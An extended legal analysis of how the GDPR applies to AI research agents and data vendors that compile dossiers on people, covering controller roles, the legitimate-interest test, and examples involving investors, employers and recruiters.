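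Italy's authority, the Garante, reached the opposite conclusion about Lusha in July 2026. It agreed that the company did not offer services to the people in its database. PPC Land's *Lusha faces 60 day deadline to erase every Italian contact it holds* (2026) reports that Lusha kept a card on each person, with contact details, job title, seniority and location, and refreshed it at least once a week. The Garante held that watching for changes was monitoring. Recital 24 of the GDPR refers to "potential subsequent" profiling, which the Garante took to mean that monitoring need not lead to profiling. Lusha relied on the French decision, but the Garante replied that it bound only the parties to that case. The Garante fined the company and ordered it to erase its Italian records.

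The wording of Recital 24 favours the Italian reading. The French reading also has some merit, since Article 3 refers to monitoring behaviour, and a change of job title is a weak example of behaviour. Neither authority's decision binds the other, so until the CJEU decides the point, the French authority can treat an American vendor of contact details as outside the GDPR while the Italian authority finds the same vendor in breach of it.

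A vendor of full dossiers has less to gain from the disagreement, because briefings like those Nyne sells involve profiling, which the CNIL found absent at Lusha. In December 2025 the CNIL applied the GDPR to an Israeli advertising company that had sorted a music service's users into audience segments by demographics and listening habits. The company was only a processor, according to Inside Privacy's *French CNIL imposes €1M GDPR fine on Israeli ad tech firm*.

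The vendor's best remaining argument is that it searches once, on request, and never updates the file. The Garante relied on the weekly refresh, and a single search is not monitoring in the everyday sense. But one search can gather ten years of someone's posts, and Recital 24 particularly mentions profiling people to make decisions about them. The argument is therefore fairly weak for a hiring dossier and stronger for an agent that returns only a job title and a phone number. The same test would apply to an American employer with no European office that assesses an engineer living in Munich.

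European customers cannot rely on the vendor's defence. In May 2026 the Garante fined an Italian firm, FeGi M&A Services, €1,000 over a promotional call to a person who said their number was not public. FeGi had found the number through Lusha. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 3219* (2026), the firm had not properly informed the person or ensured that it had acquired the data lawfully. The fine was small, but FeGi did only what any customer of a foreign data broker does.

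### Who is responsible when the agent chooses its sources?

Neither the Spanish nor the British regulator accepts that an agent can bear responsibility. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, holds the controller responsible for the means it chooses, including agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) states in *Data protection and privacy risks*, published in January 2026, that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. It concedes that developers and users do not fully control what an agent does, but they do control whether to use it and how much risk to accept.

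That settles that some organisation must answer, but not which one. The AEPD suggests asking what role each company would have if a person had done the same step by hand. Applied to the recruiter's dossier, its approach gives roughly these results:

| Party | Usual role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer that orders the dossier | Controller | It shares control if the vendor helps to decide what to collect and why |
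| Vendor of a general-purpose agent | Processor | It is a controller for any use of its own, such as training models |
| Vendor of a ready-made dossier product | Controller or joint controller | It may be a processor if it follows detailed instructions from the client |
| Developer of the language model | Processor, often working for the vendor | It is a controller for any use of its own |
| Search provider | Controller of its index | It may be a processor for the query itself |
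| Data broker | Controller of its database | Little, unless it only stores a client's own records |

The employer is a controller even if it never sees the list of pages the agent opened. A vendor's role depends on the product. The AEPD treats a company that provides a complete agent as a processor, to the extent that it handles data within the client's own processing. This fits a general research assistant that the employer rents and instructs, but it fits Nyne less well because Nyne decided in advance that a briefing should cover a person's values and decision-making.

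Under the EDPB's general guidance on controllers and processors, a processor may choose technical details such as software, but the controller must decide which data to process and about whom. In one of its examples, a law firm is a controller because it decides for itself what information to use in a client's case. An agent makes a similar choice when it decides to look into the engineer's family. The vendor designed the agent to make such choices and the employer accepted an open-ended search, so there is a good case for treating both as joint controllers. They would then have to agree how to divide their responsibilities, but the engineer could exercise her rights against either. If the dossier unlawfully harmed her, she could in principle claim full compensation from one, which could then recover a share from the other.

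The model developer receives the dossier subject's name with every request, but it remains a processor as long as it only returns answers. The AEPD gives retraining and security as examples of further uses, which may be lawful but need their own justification.

A search provider fits two of the AEPD's categories at once. It is a processor when it receives personal data to carry out a task for the client, and a separate controller when it supplies personal data from its own records. In its 2014 ruling against Google, the CJEU treated the search engine's operator as a controller of its search results, and this will usually be the role that matters to the engineer. Whether the provider is also a controller of the query, which contains her name and employer, depends largely on whether it keeps queries for its own purposes.

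Data brokers are controllers of the data they sell, and an employer that takes data from one becomes a controller of its copy. The employer needs its own legal ground and, as FeGi discovered, has to check where the data came from. The AEPD expects the controller to document the data flows, identify each third party and establish its role, which an employer can hardly do for a source the agent finds halfway through a search. The employer can restrict the agent to services the employer has already checked, or accept responsibility for whatever the agent finds, including records from a leaked customer file.

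Personal data can also flow from the customer to the provider. PPC Land reports that Lusha could extract contacts from inboxes that customers connected to it. The Garante thought that those customers had apparently passed on other people's data without a legal basis and might be separately liable. The AEPD adds that an agent might accept terms or give consent on its user's behalf in exchange for access to a service. An employer could therefore take on obligations to a website that none of its staff know about.

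### Employees who use an agent without permission

If the firm forbids research agents and the recruiter uses a private account to vet the engineer anyway, the firm probably remains the controller, because the recruiter is still filling a vacancy for it. In 2024 the CJEU held, in a case against the German legal publisher juris, that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely by showing that an employee ignored its instructions. An unenforced written ban is therefore a weak defence. The firm may be worse off than if it had bought the agent itself, because it has no contract with the vendor, and the terms of a private account may let the vendor reuse the data.

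If the recruiter instead uses the firm's subscription to investigate a former partner, the purpose is the recruiter's own. That makes the recruiter the controller, unless they keep the result private, in which case the search falls within the household exemption. The firm may still have to explain why its systems allowed the search. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had leaked the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business.

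Many real cases will fall between these two. A manager might look up an applicant at home out of curiosity and mention the findings to the interview panel the next day. If the panel takes them into account, the firm becomes a controller of the data because it is using the data for its own purpose, even though it never ordered a search. The ICO warns that data protection officers may struggle to keep track when staff experiment with agents, some of which exist only for a single task. If the engineer asked the firm whether it held a dossier on her, its officer might mistakenly say no because he or she didn't know about the search.

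## What must a claim of legitimate interest show?

A firm that orders dossiers for recruitment or sales will nearly always have to claim a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) GDPR. The claim succeeds only if the firm shows that it or a third party is pursuing a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that the interests, rights and freedoms of the person concerned do not override it.

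The EDPB adopted the final version of its main guidance on the test, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026. The EDPB regards legitimate interest as neither a last resort nor a ground to choose because the others look stricter. The final text replaces a 2024 consultation draft of the same name, which contains many worked examples. The lawyer Etienne Wery writes in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (2026) that the EDPB softened its position between the two versions, mostly on how to weigh the controller's interests against those of the people whose data it processes.

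The EDPB also commissioned a non-binding study, published in 2026, of how national authorities apply the test. McIntyre's *One-Stop-Shop case digest on the legal basis of "legitimate interest"* reviews decisions in cross-border cases, where one national authority leads and the others cooperate. According to PPC Land, it covers 62 of these decisions and five binding decisions of the EDPB, all from December 2018 to June 2025. The law firm Matheson, in *EDPB publish OSS case digest on legitimate interest under the GDPR*, lists the four main reasons why controllers could not rely on legitimate interest. They had made no proper assessment before they started, described their interest too vaguely, went further than necessary, or failed the balancing test, usually because they did something people could not reasonably have expected. Most of the cases concerned online marketing and shopping, and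 none concerned the monitoring of employees, so the digest is only an indirect guide to hiring.

### A lawful, precise and present interest

An interest is the broader benefit a controller hopes to gain, while a purpose is the specific reason for processing the data. For the recruiter, the interest might be filling a senior engineering post, and the purpose of one search might be to confirm that a candidate holds a required licence. One interest can involve many purposes, and the controller must assess each one. Filling the post may justify checking the licence but not writing a paragraph on the candidate's temperament.

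The interest must be lawful. In the EDPB's 2024 draft, a seller of electronic cigarettes has no legitimate interest in emailing promotions to its customers, because EU tobacco rules generally prohibit such emails. A building firm that compiled dossiers to keep union organisers off its sites would also have no legitimate interest wherever the law forbids such blacklists.

The controller must also state the interest clearly. One of the EDPB's examples is a neighbourhood group that wants cameras "for the greater good of society" but cannot name a particular safety problem. In a Swedish case in the digest, an online media firm told its visitors that it relied on legitimate interest to profile them and process their precise location. It had taken this wording from its cookie banner supplier and could not tell the Swedish authority what the interest was. The authority held that a controller remains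 responsible even when it follows a supplier's recommendation. An employer that copies "improving talent decisions" from a dossier vendor's website would have the same difficulty explaining its interest.

Finally, the interest must exist when the data is processed. The EDPB's example is a newspaper that builds a database of former subscribers in case it one day launches a magazine. A company that profiles 500 engineers because it might open an office in their city is doing much the same. A recruitment agency has a better argument, since its daily business is matching people to vacancies and it has a real interest in knowing who is available even when no particular vacancy is open. That argument supports listing engineers and their skills more easily than recording their hobbies.

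An ordinary business reason can be a legitimate interest. The Dutch tennis federation, KNLTB, sold its members' names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses to sponsors, including a gambling company. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €525,000, reasoning that an interest is legitimate only if some law recognises it. In October 2024 the CJEU rejected that reasoning and held that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, provided that it does not conflict with the law (case C-621/22). A sales team can therefore rely on its wish to sell. The ruling helped the federation less than this suggests, because the court also raised concerns about necessity and gambling.

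The interest can belong to a third party, which matters to a vendor that counts as a controller. In an EDPB example, a scooter owner asks a taxi company for the name of a passenger who damaged his scooter, so that he can claim compensation. The taxi company may be able to rely on the owner's interest. A vendor that researches one engineer for one named client can make the same argument about the client's interest, though the EDPB notes that necessity is generally harder to show for someone else's interest and that people are less likely to expect such processing.

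A vendor may not be able to justify its dossiers by claiming that they help to catch criminals. In a 2023 ruling against Meta, the CJEU held that a commercial company cannot generally rely on an interest in detecting crime that is unrelated to its business. The Swedish authority followed this ruling in its decision on Flightradar, a service that tracks aircraft. It accepted that Flightradar could rely on other people's interest in monitoring air traffic, partly because researchers, journalists and public bodies use the data, but it refused to count the data's use in police investigations.

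### Necessity

The processing must be necessary for the controller's interest, not merely useful. The controller must consider whether it could reasonably achieve that interest just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. If it could, it cannot rely on legitimate interest. The CJEU has held that the processing may go only as far as is strictly necessary, and it reads this requirement together with data minimisation.

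In the tennis case the court pointed out that the federation could instead have told its members about the sponsors in advance and asked whether they wanted their details passed on. Likewise, a recruiter who has found an engineer can write to her. The recruiter has to do some searching first to identify her, but that justifies looking at little more than her professional page.

Recruiters will object that people leave things out when asked, but this objection is weak for facts that a document can prove. A university certificate is better evidence of a degree than a dossier, which is likely to contain mistakes, and the certificate costs the employer less than even a $3 search. The objection is stronger for things a candidate would hide, such as a record of harassing colleagues under a pseudonym, because asking her is not an equally effective way to find out.

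Even when its aim is legitimate, the controller has to consider a narrower search. Worldcoin, which uses iris scans to prove that people are unique, wanted to keep users' iris codes after they closed their accounts, so that banned users could not return under a new identity. The Bavarian authority accepted the aim but rejected the method, because it placed "every user under general suspicion" when Worldcoin could have asked the connected services whether a particular user was blocked. An employer that searches for every applicant's hidden accounts has a similar problem, because it could wait until it has a specific reason for concern.

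In other decisions in the digest, the personal data was unnecessary because an ordinary alternative existed. A hotel did not need guests' photographs to prevent fraud because it could check surnames and room numbers or ask for a signature. A company could not make customers supply a phone number for customer service when email worked as well. Employers will often have similarly simple, inexpensive alternatives when hiring.

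Timing matters as well. German decisions on the online retailer Zalando allowed it to check a customer's credit before selling on invoice, but only after the customer had filled a basket, entered the addresses, chosen to pay by invoice and confirmed the choice. Until then Zalando did not need the credit information. If an employer needs a background check only for the person it is about to hire, running one on all 200 people who sent a CV is premature.

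A controller can make almost any dossier look necessary by describing its aim broadly enough. There are several less intrusive ways to confirm a licence, for example, but only a dossier will serve the aim of understanding the whole person. The rule that the interest must be precise limits this tactic. So does an EDPB decision on Instagram, in which the board disregarded the benefits that child users with business accounts might gain from having their contact details published. Only the interests of the controller or a third party count towards necessity, so a recruiter cannot call a dossier necessary because the engineer might be glad to hear about the job.

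### Balancing

A controller that meets the earlier requirements must then weigh its interest against the effects on the data subject. The EDPB considers the nature of the data, the context, the likely consequences and what the person could reasonably expect. The test aims to prevent disproportionate impact, so the controller's interest can prevail even if the processing intrudes on the person to some extent.

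**The data and their context.** People generally regard their finances and movements as more private than their professional role, and special categories of data, such as health data, need a separate justification under Article 9. Under the 2024 draft, the controller should also consider how much data it holds on each person, whether it combines data sets, how accessible the data were, and what power it has over the person. A 12,800-word dossier held by an employer raises serious concerns on nearly all of these factors. If the person published the information, that can count in the controller's favour, but it does not by itself make the processing lawful.

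The strongest authority on combining scattered facts is the CJEU's 2014 *Google Spain* ruling (C-131/12), which concerned a newspaper notice about a Spanish man's debts. The court reasoned that searching for a person's name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of what the web holds about that person. The overview may touch on many parts of the person's private life, and it lets the user build a more or less detailed profile from facts they could otherwise have connected only with great difficulty, if at all. The court therefore treated the search engine's processing as a separate interference, additional to the newspaper's.

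The court also held that the search engine's economic interest alone could not justify such a serious interference. The person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the information through a name search, but this can change if, for example, the person plays a role in public life.

A research agent does more of what worried the court, because it also reads the pages, draws conclusions from them, and can add accounts that a search for the name would not return. In the agent's favor, a dossier may reach only one recruiter, while a page of search results is open to the whole world. But a search engine also serves everyone's access to information, a weighty interest that a private hiring file does not serve. The court still allowed name searches, but gave people a right to have particular links removed after an assessment of their case.

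**Consequences.** The controller must consider what may happen to the person, including exclusion, damage to reputation and loss of negotiating power. It must also consider what recipients will do with the data. In the tennis case, the CJEU thought it relevant that passing members' details to a gambling company could expose them to the risk of addiction. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells dossiers to anyone who pays should consider that some buyers may be stalkers.

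Under German labour law, employees may lie when an employer asks about pregnancy, illness, union membership or religion and the question has nothing to do with the work. In the Worldcoin decision, the Bavarian authority objected that biometric identification takes this protection away. An agent that looks up the answer without asking the employee has the same effect.

Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, the balancing test considers whether people could reasonably expect the processing when, and in the context in which, their data was collected. According to PPC Land, controllers in the digest most commonly lost the test on this point. The EDPB warns controllers not to confuse reasonable expectations with common practice in their industry. Even if every recruiter bought an agent, engineers would not necessarily expect to be profiled. A privacy notice does not create the expectation by itself either,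 although people who are not informed are more likely to be surprised by the processing.

In a French case, a chain of phone shops had bought people's contact details from data brokers to call and text them. The French authority found that these people could not have expected to hear from the chain, because the brokers had not told them who might receive their details. The Czech authority reached a similar view of an antivirus company that had passed on the pseudonymised browsing histories of about 100 million users. People install such software to protect their privacy, and the authority took the public outcry as evidence that users were surprised. In an example from the EDPB, people who post pictures of themselves on social media do not expect a company to print them on its flyers.

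People's expectations can also help the controller. When a Swedish company sent customers' order details to a fraud prevention service that its privacy notice did not name, the authority called this a minor deficiency, since people who buy on credit can expect such checks. According to Matheson, authorities gave controllers considerable latitude on fraud. Unlike someone who asks to buy on credit, the engineer has not started a transaction in which checking makes sense.

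If the balancing test goes against the controller, it may add safeguards and repeat the test. The EDPB's 2024 draft counted only safeguards beyond what the GDPR already requires, such as letting people object without meeting the usual conditions. Wery reports that the final version also counts safeguards the GDPR already requires. The final version also accepts that legitimate interests differ in weight and that the benefits of the processing belong in the balance. A recruiter may therefore cite the benefit to the engineer at this stage, though not to show necessity.

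These changes help a careful employer more than a secretive one. Limited storage and strict access controls now carry some weight, but a firm that never told the engineer about the dossier can't claim to have been open. The new approach also leaves the reasoning in *Google Spain* unchanged, because the EDPB's guidance cannot overrule the court.

### The draft guidelines on scraping

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026*, adopted for consultation in July 2026, apply the same test to data scraped to train generative AI, so they are relevant to dossiers only by analogy. The EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version yet. The American privacy group EPIC has urged the EDPB to go further.

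The EDPB's rule of thumb is that people are more likely to expect others to process data that they themselves have made visible to everyone. The degree of visibility matters, since a freely accessible blog is more public than a post that only some members of a social network can see. The website's own restrictions also matter, as do the person's age and public position and any relationship with the organisation doing the scraping. In one EDPB example, an open content-sharing platform does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen, so they can reasonably expect third parties to scrape their data to develop AI models. In another, the platform tells users that it does not allow such use and has technical barriers against robots, so they cannot reasonably expect it.

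Using an open platform does not mean that people expect someone to compile a dossier on them. The EDPB states that people cannot always be assumed to expect every controller to reuse their data for every purpose. Someone may accept that a language model will learn from a million photographs, including theirs, and still be surprised that a recruiter has a file on their holidays.

The EDPB suggests that excluding personal data a scraper can reach only by logging in could help tip the balance. This is not a flat prohibition, but an organisation whose agent signs in to a social network with an employee's account would find it hard to argue that it collected only public information. The EDPB also suggests excluding some data on open sites, where people may not realise what others can obtain. Its examples are online directories that anyone can search for a name and address, and technical interfaces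 that give a scraper time stamps an ordinary visitor would not see. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built inferred programmers' time zones from similar data.

Training and profiling affect people differently, and comparing them tends to make profiling look easier to justify than it is. A developer collecting text for a model usually has no interest in any particular person. The EDPB thinks such a developer may generally pass the balancing test if, among other things, it uses only open sources where people have manifestly made the content public, and takes steps to stop the model from reproducing personal data. A dossier vendor cannot adopt that last safeguard, because it sells personal data. It can, however, delete a dossier more easily than a developer can remove a person from a trained model.

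The EDPB warns that people may censor themselves if others can use an AI model to identify those who meant to speak anonymously, especially when the model is connected to a web search tool. It also mentions the use of models for profiling. These concerns apply directly to research agents, which Lermen and colleagues have shown can identify pseudonymous users. The EDPB treats such harms as possible side effects of training, but a dossier-building agent identifies and profiles people as part of its ordinary operation.

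### Assessing a search that has not yet chosen its sources

The controller must carry out and document the assessment before the processing begins. The EDPB's final guidelines kept this rule from the 2024 draft, and breaking it is the first failure on Matheson's list. Authorities have mostly refused to let a controller switch to legitimate interest once they have rejected its original legal ground, because people had by then lost the chance to learn what the interest was and to object. In the one exception in the digest, the Estonian authority let a ride-hailing company change its ground for recording drivers' ratings of passengers, but the company's terms had already mentioned legitimate interest in a general way, and it had substantially reworked the system with the authority's help.

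This rule is hard to apply to an agent that picks its pages as it goes. Nobody knows at the start how private the data will be or whether the people who published the pages would expect this use. The EDPB's scraping draft separates targeted scraping, which follows collection criteria, from untargeted scraping, in which software may follow every link it discovers. The EDPB sees a greater risk in untargeted scraping that the controller will have little idea of what it is collecting. An agent compiling a dossier targets a particular person, but its choice of sources is largely untargeted.

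The GDPR does not forbid inquiries, even though no detective knows in advance what one will turn up. The controller has to assess a type of processing but need not approve each page. A firm could decide beforehand that it wants to confirm a licence and two previous jobs, that the agent may consult the licensing register and the candidate's professional profile, and that the search ends when it has the answers. The firm could then judge the effect on the candidate fairly well without knowing what the register contains.

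An instruction to find out everything relevant about the engineer gives the firm no such basis. The EDPB's 2024 draft lets controllers make a combined assessment when many people clearly share the same interests, as with security cameras. But it says controllers should pay more attention to specific circumstances as the intrusion grows, and it particularly cautions against general assumptions about employees. One assessment might therefore cover a licence check on 200 people, but it could hardly cover 200 open-ended dossiers, since one might include a parent's disappearance and another a relative in a psychiatric institution.

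The firm might instead let the agent apply the assessment as it goes by checking each search result against a list of permitted sources and subjects before opening the page. This is more defensible, though the search already counts as processing, and the snippets it returns may contain private facts. The firm would also need evidence that the model applies the list reliably. A trial run is only limited evidence, because the next run may take a different path. If the agent meets a kind of source that the firm never considered, it has to leave that source alone until someone has assessed it, because a justification written after the agent has found something useful comes too late.

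Wery asks how far an authority may replace a controller's judgement with its own when the controller has acted reasonably. He thinks authorities should show restraint, and finds the guidelines unclear on the limits. An employer could ask for that restraint if it had set narrow questions, recorded why it needed the answers and kept the agent to those questions. If it had let the agent choose the sources, the authority would have no judgement by the employer to respect.

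## How does the test come out for executives, employees, job applicants and sales prospects?

Investors, employers and sales teams looked people up long before AI agents could do it for them. By 2017, about 60% of employers screened candidates on social networks, according to a CareerBuilder survey of more than 2,000 employers cited in The Irish Times' *EU regulators clamp down on employer social media searches*. A firm that orders dossiers can therefore argue that it is using a cheaper tool for something firms already did.

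No published ruling appears to concern a research agent's dossier in any of these four situations. The results below are inferred from rulings and guidance about older methods, and some are better supported than others.

### Is a dossier only cheaper vetting?

The GDPR governs what a controller does with personal data, whatever tool it uses. If a solicitor may spend an afternoon reading about a chief executive before a takeover, an agent that reads the same pages in ten minutes probably needs no different justification. The agent is in some ways less intrusive, since it does not follow people or question their neighbours. Reading widely can also protect the person, because an agent that has only a name and a job title is more likely to confuse them with someone else of the same name.

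Critics answer that open-ended research fails the necessity step because the client never needed most of what it returns. An employer that wants to confirm a licence needs one fact, but an agent may return dozens. People who compile a profile by hand leave things out because writing them down takes time, so manual research used to achieve some data minimisation. Time doesn't limit an agent in the same way, so it won't leave things out unless someone builds in a limit.

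The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that the EDPB replaced in 2018, published its Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work partly because monitoring technology had become much cheaper for employers. The opinion refers to *Köpke v Germany* (2010), in which a supermarket had secretly filmed a cashier it suspected of theft. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the filming, but observed that the competing interests might carry different weight in future as technology developed.

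Investors and employers have long vetted people, which shows that they have a real interest in doing so. But having an interest is the easiest step of the test, and the history doesn't show that the old methods were lawful. In the German case described below, a university official only typed an applicant's name into Google, and the applicant won compensation.

Every inquiry turns up facts that prove not to matter, so the critics go too far if they treat each unused fact as proof that a search was unnecessary. A fairer test is whether the controller had reason to expect, before searching, that a particular kind of source would answer its question. A controller checking whether someone holds a licence could expect that of a licensing register, but not of a relative's Instagram account. This version of the test is an inference from the case law, but it explains most of the results that follow.

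### An investor checks a chief executive

A private equity firm plans to buy a machine-tool maker whose chief executive will stay on. The firm wants to know whether he has misled earlier investors or run companies that failed. Its agent searches company registers, insolvency notices, court rulings, the trade press, property records, and his and his relatives' social media accounts. The searches of his business record would probably pass the test, but the others would probably fail.

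The CJEU has nearly settled that the firm has a legitimate interest. In 2024 it considered investors in property funds who wanted the names of their fellow investors so they could offer to buy their shares. The EDPB's 2024 draft cites this interest as likely to be legitimate in principle, depending on the circumstances. But the interest alone did not entitle the investors to the names, and the court suggested that an investor could ask the fund to pass on a message instead.

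The firm's best authority is *Manni* (2017), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Salvatore Manni was the sole director of an Italian building company with properties to sell in a tourist complex. He blamed poor sales on the companies register, which showed that he had run an earlier company that went insolvent in 1992. A court in Lecce ordered the local chamber of commerce, which kept the register, to anonymise the link and pay him €2,000. On appeal, Italy's highest court asked the CJEU whether people in his position had a right to such treatment.

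The CJEU held that former directors have no general right to have their data removed from the company register, even years after the company is dissolved. A limited company offers outsiders no security except its assets, so they need to know who runs it, and anyone may consult the register without giving a reason. EU countries may let former directors ask for restricted access in exceptional cases, once enough time has passed. The court added that a former director's slow sales of holiday flats would not alone justify a restriction, because the buyers had a legitimate interest in the information. A firm buying a company has at least as good a reason to check the register as someone buying a holiday flat.

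But the ruling covers much less information than a dossier would contain. The court found the disclosure proportionate partly because the register listed only a few items, the directors' identities and functions, and partly because directors know about the requirement when they take the job. Neither reason applies to a chief executive's holiday photographs. Manni had also complained that a specialised rating company, the closest thing in the case to a dossier vendor, had processed his register data, but the court stated that it was not deciding about that company. The court also confirmed that information about someone's professional activity is still personal data, so even a search confined to an executive's career has to pass the test.

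An investor can also learn about a chief executive by asking. Buyers of companies routinely send the seller long questionnaires and make it promise in the contract that the answers are true. Asking intrudes less than a search but works badly against someone who lies, so some independent checking still passes the necessity step.

The chief executive's private life is harder to connect with the purchase:

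- **Family.** A relative can matter to a deal, for example if the chief executive's brother owns the company's main supplier. But the buyer can start from the list of suppliers, look up who owns them and ask the chief executive whether he is related to any of the owners. It does not need to begin with his family.
- **Home.** His address and what he paid for the house reveal almost nothing about the company. Signs that he has been taking money from it would change that, but the buyer would then have a specific reason to look.
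- **Health.** A buyer might well care that he has a heart condition. It can protect itself by insuring against his death or illness, with a medical examination that he agrees to. Health data also need a separate justification under Article 9.

The age of the information matters as well as its subject. In 2023 the CJEU held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could not keep information about people's release from their debts for longer than the public insolvency register did. That case concerned private individuals, not company directors, whose entries may stay on the companies register indefinitely. Still, an agent that searches old copies of web pages may find a personal bankruptcy that the official register has deleted, and the firm would struggle to justify using that information.

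The research most likely to pass the test covers the chief executive and perhaps one or two others on whom the deal depends, and starts once talks are serious. The agent answers written questions, such as whether the chief executive has run a company that failed. It uses company registers, current insolvency notices, regulators' lists of sanctions, reports of business litigation and the trade press, most of which a careful accountant would have checked anyway.

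### An employer profiles a current employee

An insurance company might use an AI agent every quarter to profile each of its claims handlers, looking for signs that they may resign, leak information or embarrass the firm. The agent would read LinkedIn, personal social media, discussion forums and local news. This profiling would almost certainly be unlawful.

The insurer's claims handlers see customers' medical records and could sell them, and one of them might be working secretly for a competitor. Recital 47 of the GDPR gives people in the service of the controller as an example of a relationship in which a legitimate interest could exist. A firm that finds out early that an employee plans to leave can offer a raise, which might benefit the employee too.

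The Article 29 Working Party concluded that employers should not screen their staff's social media profiles as a general practice. Employers could use the profiles to collect information about employees' friends, beliefs, habits and whereabouts, and so intrude on their private and family life. An employer that relies on legitimate interest must use the least intrusive method and target a specific area of risk. The Working Party also warned that monitoring can deter people from reporting wrongdoing, because they often need anonymity to do so. A research agent makes this concern more serious, because it may be able to link a pseudonymous post about fraudulent claims handling to the employee who wrote it.

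Unequal bargaining power affects the test at several points. The Working Party thought that employees can seldom give, refuse or withdraw consent freely, so the insurer cannot rely on signed consent forms. Their right to object is also less useful than it looks, because an employee who objects to being profiled may seem to have something to hide. The EDPB's 2024 draft lists the employment relationship as a reason to assess the effects of processing differently.

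A German case about older methods suggests how courts might approach a search directed at one person. In *8 AZR 225/23* (2024), an employer had paid private detectives to watch an employee it suspected of faking illness. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) left in place an award of €1,500 to the employee, because the employer had lacked good enough reason to doubt his medical certificate. That employer at least had a suspicion, whereas the insurer profiles all its claims handlers without suspecting any of them.

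Article 88 of the GDPR allows EU countries to set more specific rules on employees' data, from recruitment to dismissal, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must include suitable measures to protect employees' dignity, interests and rights. The result of the test can therefore differ between countries. The Working Party noted that its recruitment examples were not valid in Portugal, which had stricter special rules.

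Article 88 does not allow a country merely to repeat the GDPR in its own words. In March 2023 the CJEU held that a data protection law in the German state of Hesse did this and was not a valid specific rule. According to a paper by the law firm network ILN, the Federal Labour Court then set aside the almost identical national provision, and German employers now rely directly on the GDPR's legal grounds. Germany's data protection authorities had already asked for a separate employee data law in April 2022, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Applicant Data Protection and Recruiting* (2024). A ministerial draft of October 2024 proposed rules on open and secret monitoring and on AI in HR departments.

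An agreement with the works council, the body that represents staff inside a company, will not protect the insurer either, because a court could still rule the quarterly dossiers unlawful. The German law firm FGvW describes a company that tested the personnel software Workday under such an agreement. The agreement allowed it to transfer details such as employees' names, places of work and business phone numbers, but the company also transferred salaries, home addresses, marital status and tax numbers. In December 2024, the CJEU held in that case that such an agreement must itself comply with the GDPR's principles and legal grounds, and that courts may fully review whether the processing is necessary.

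The insurer could probably justify a much narrower check. In an example from the Working Party, an employer checks the LinkedIn profiles of former employees to see whether they are respecting a non-compete clause. This may be lawful if the employer checks only the people bound by the clause and only while it lasts, cannot find out in a less invasive way, and has told them about the checks. An agent could do this well because it has to find out only whether a named person now works for a competitor.

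By analogy, an insurer that has a concrete reason to think a claims handler runs a rival business could look for her name in the company register and read the business's website. It should write down the reason first and stop when it has the answer. It is less certain whether the insurer could do this without warning her, and that depends heavily on national law. In *Köpke*, the employer already suspected the cashier, and the filming lasted two weeks and covered only the area around the till.

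### A recruiter ranks applicants

A firm advertises one senior engineering post and receives 200 applications. Its recruiter has an agent compile a dossier on every applicant from professional profiles, code repositories, conference pages, social media and forums, and then ranks the applicants. The firm has a legitimate interest in choosing the best person and catching false claims on CVs, but researching every applicant this way would probably fail both remaining steps of the test.

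The recruiter is in a better position than the insurer in some respects. The applicants have asked the firm to evaluate them, and many engineers put code and conference talks online so that employers will notice them. Managers will look candidates up even if policy forbids it, and they may look more closely at people whose names seem unfamiliar. An agent that ran the same search on everyone might treat applicants more equally.

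The regulators' main guidance on job applicants is the Working Party's Opinion 2/2017, which does not bind courts or companies. A lawyer quoted by The Irish Times called it "very persuasive" because of who wrote it. Under the Opinion, employers may not assume that they can use a social media profile just because it is public. They should consider whether the applicant keeps the profile for business or private purposes, and may collect only what is necessary and relevant to the job. They must inform applicants before they start, and should generally delete the data once it is clear that a person will not get the job. They may not require applicants to accept them as a "friend" to see more.

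The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Article 29 Working Party publishes opinion regarding data processing at work*, infers that an applicant's Facebook profile is most likely off limits even if it is public, while a LinkedIn profile is likely acceptable. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the purpose of a profile matters more than the website. A photographer's Instagram account, for example, may be her portfolio. The Working Party also allowed for social media checks when they are directly relevant to the job, for example because the role carries specific risks. A charity hiring a spokesperson could probably read candidates' public statements, provided it mentions this in the job advertisement.

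Under the EDPB's 2024 draft, an employer may have an overriding legitimate interest in checking a particular professional certificate mentioned in a CV, if the certificate is essential for doing the job well. The draft discusses this under fraud prevention and adds that the fraud must be of substantial importance. A firm checking every line of 200 CVs would struggle to claim that each check meets that requirement.

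Even an online search for a job applicant's name can lead to an award against the employer. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a lawyer applied to a German state university for a post covering about 18 months of parental leave. Before the interview, an official searched for his name online and found a fraud conviction that was not yet final. The university rejected him without telling him that the conviction counted against him. The regional labour court in Düsseldorf awarded him €1,000 because the university had not properly informed him, and the Federal Labour Court upheld the award in June 2025.

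Lawyers disagree about whether the search itself was lawful. The Düsseldorf court thought it was, because the applicant had started the process by applying, which brought the search under the contract ground in Article 6(1)(b), and because a public employer must verify that candidates are suitable. The court did not decide whether employers may run such checks without a specific reason. According to Orrick's *Navigating Employee Privacy* (2025), the Federal Labour Court found no valid legal basis for collecting the data about the criminal proceedings. GÖRG's *Background checks during the application process* reports instead that the federal court affirmed the lower court's ruling, under which a check is lawful if there is a specific reason for it. Härting's *Google applicant search 2.0* goes further and reads both courts as permitting internet searches in principle if the employer informs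 the applicant.

Part of the explanation may be that the answer did not affect the compensation. As Härting notes, the federal court held that several breaches in the same processing do not automatically increase it. Only Härting's reading leaves much room for searching every applicant, so a cautious employer would not rely on it.

The case is an imperfect guide for private firms, because a university performing its public tasks cannot rely on legitimate interest, and a private employer cannot point to a public employer's duty to select the most suitable candidate. The applicant recovered nothing for losing the job, because the conviction raised justified doubts about his suitability. An employer that breaks the rules and finds something damaging may therefore pay €1,000 and still be free to reject the person. This weakens the deterrent, though 200 unlawful dossiers could lead to 200 claims.

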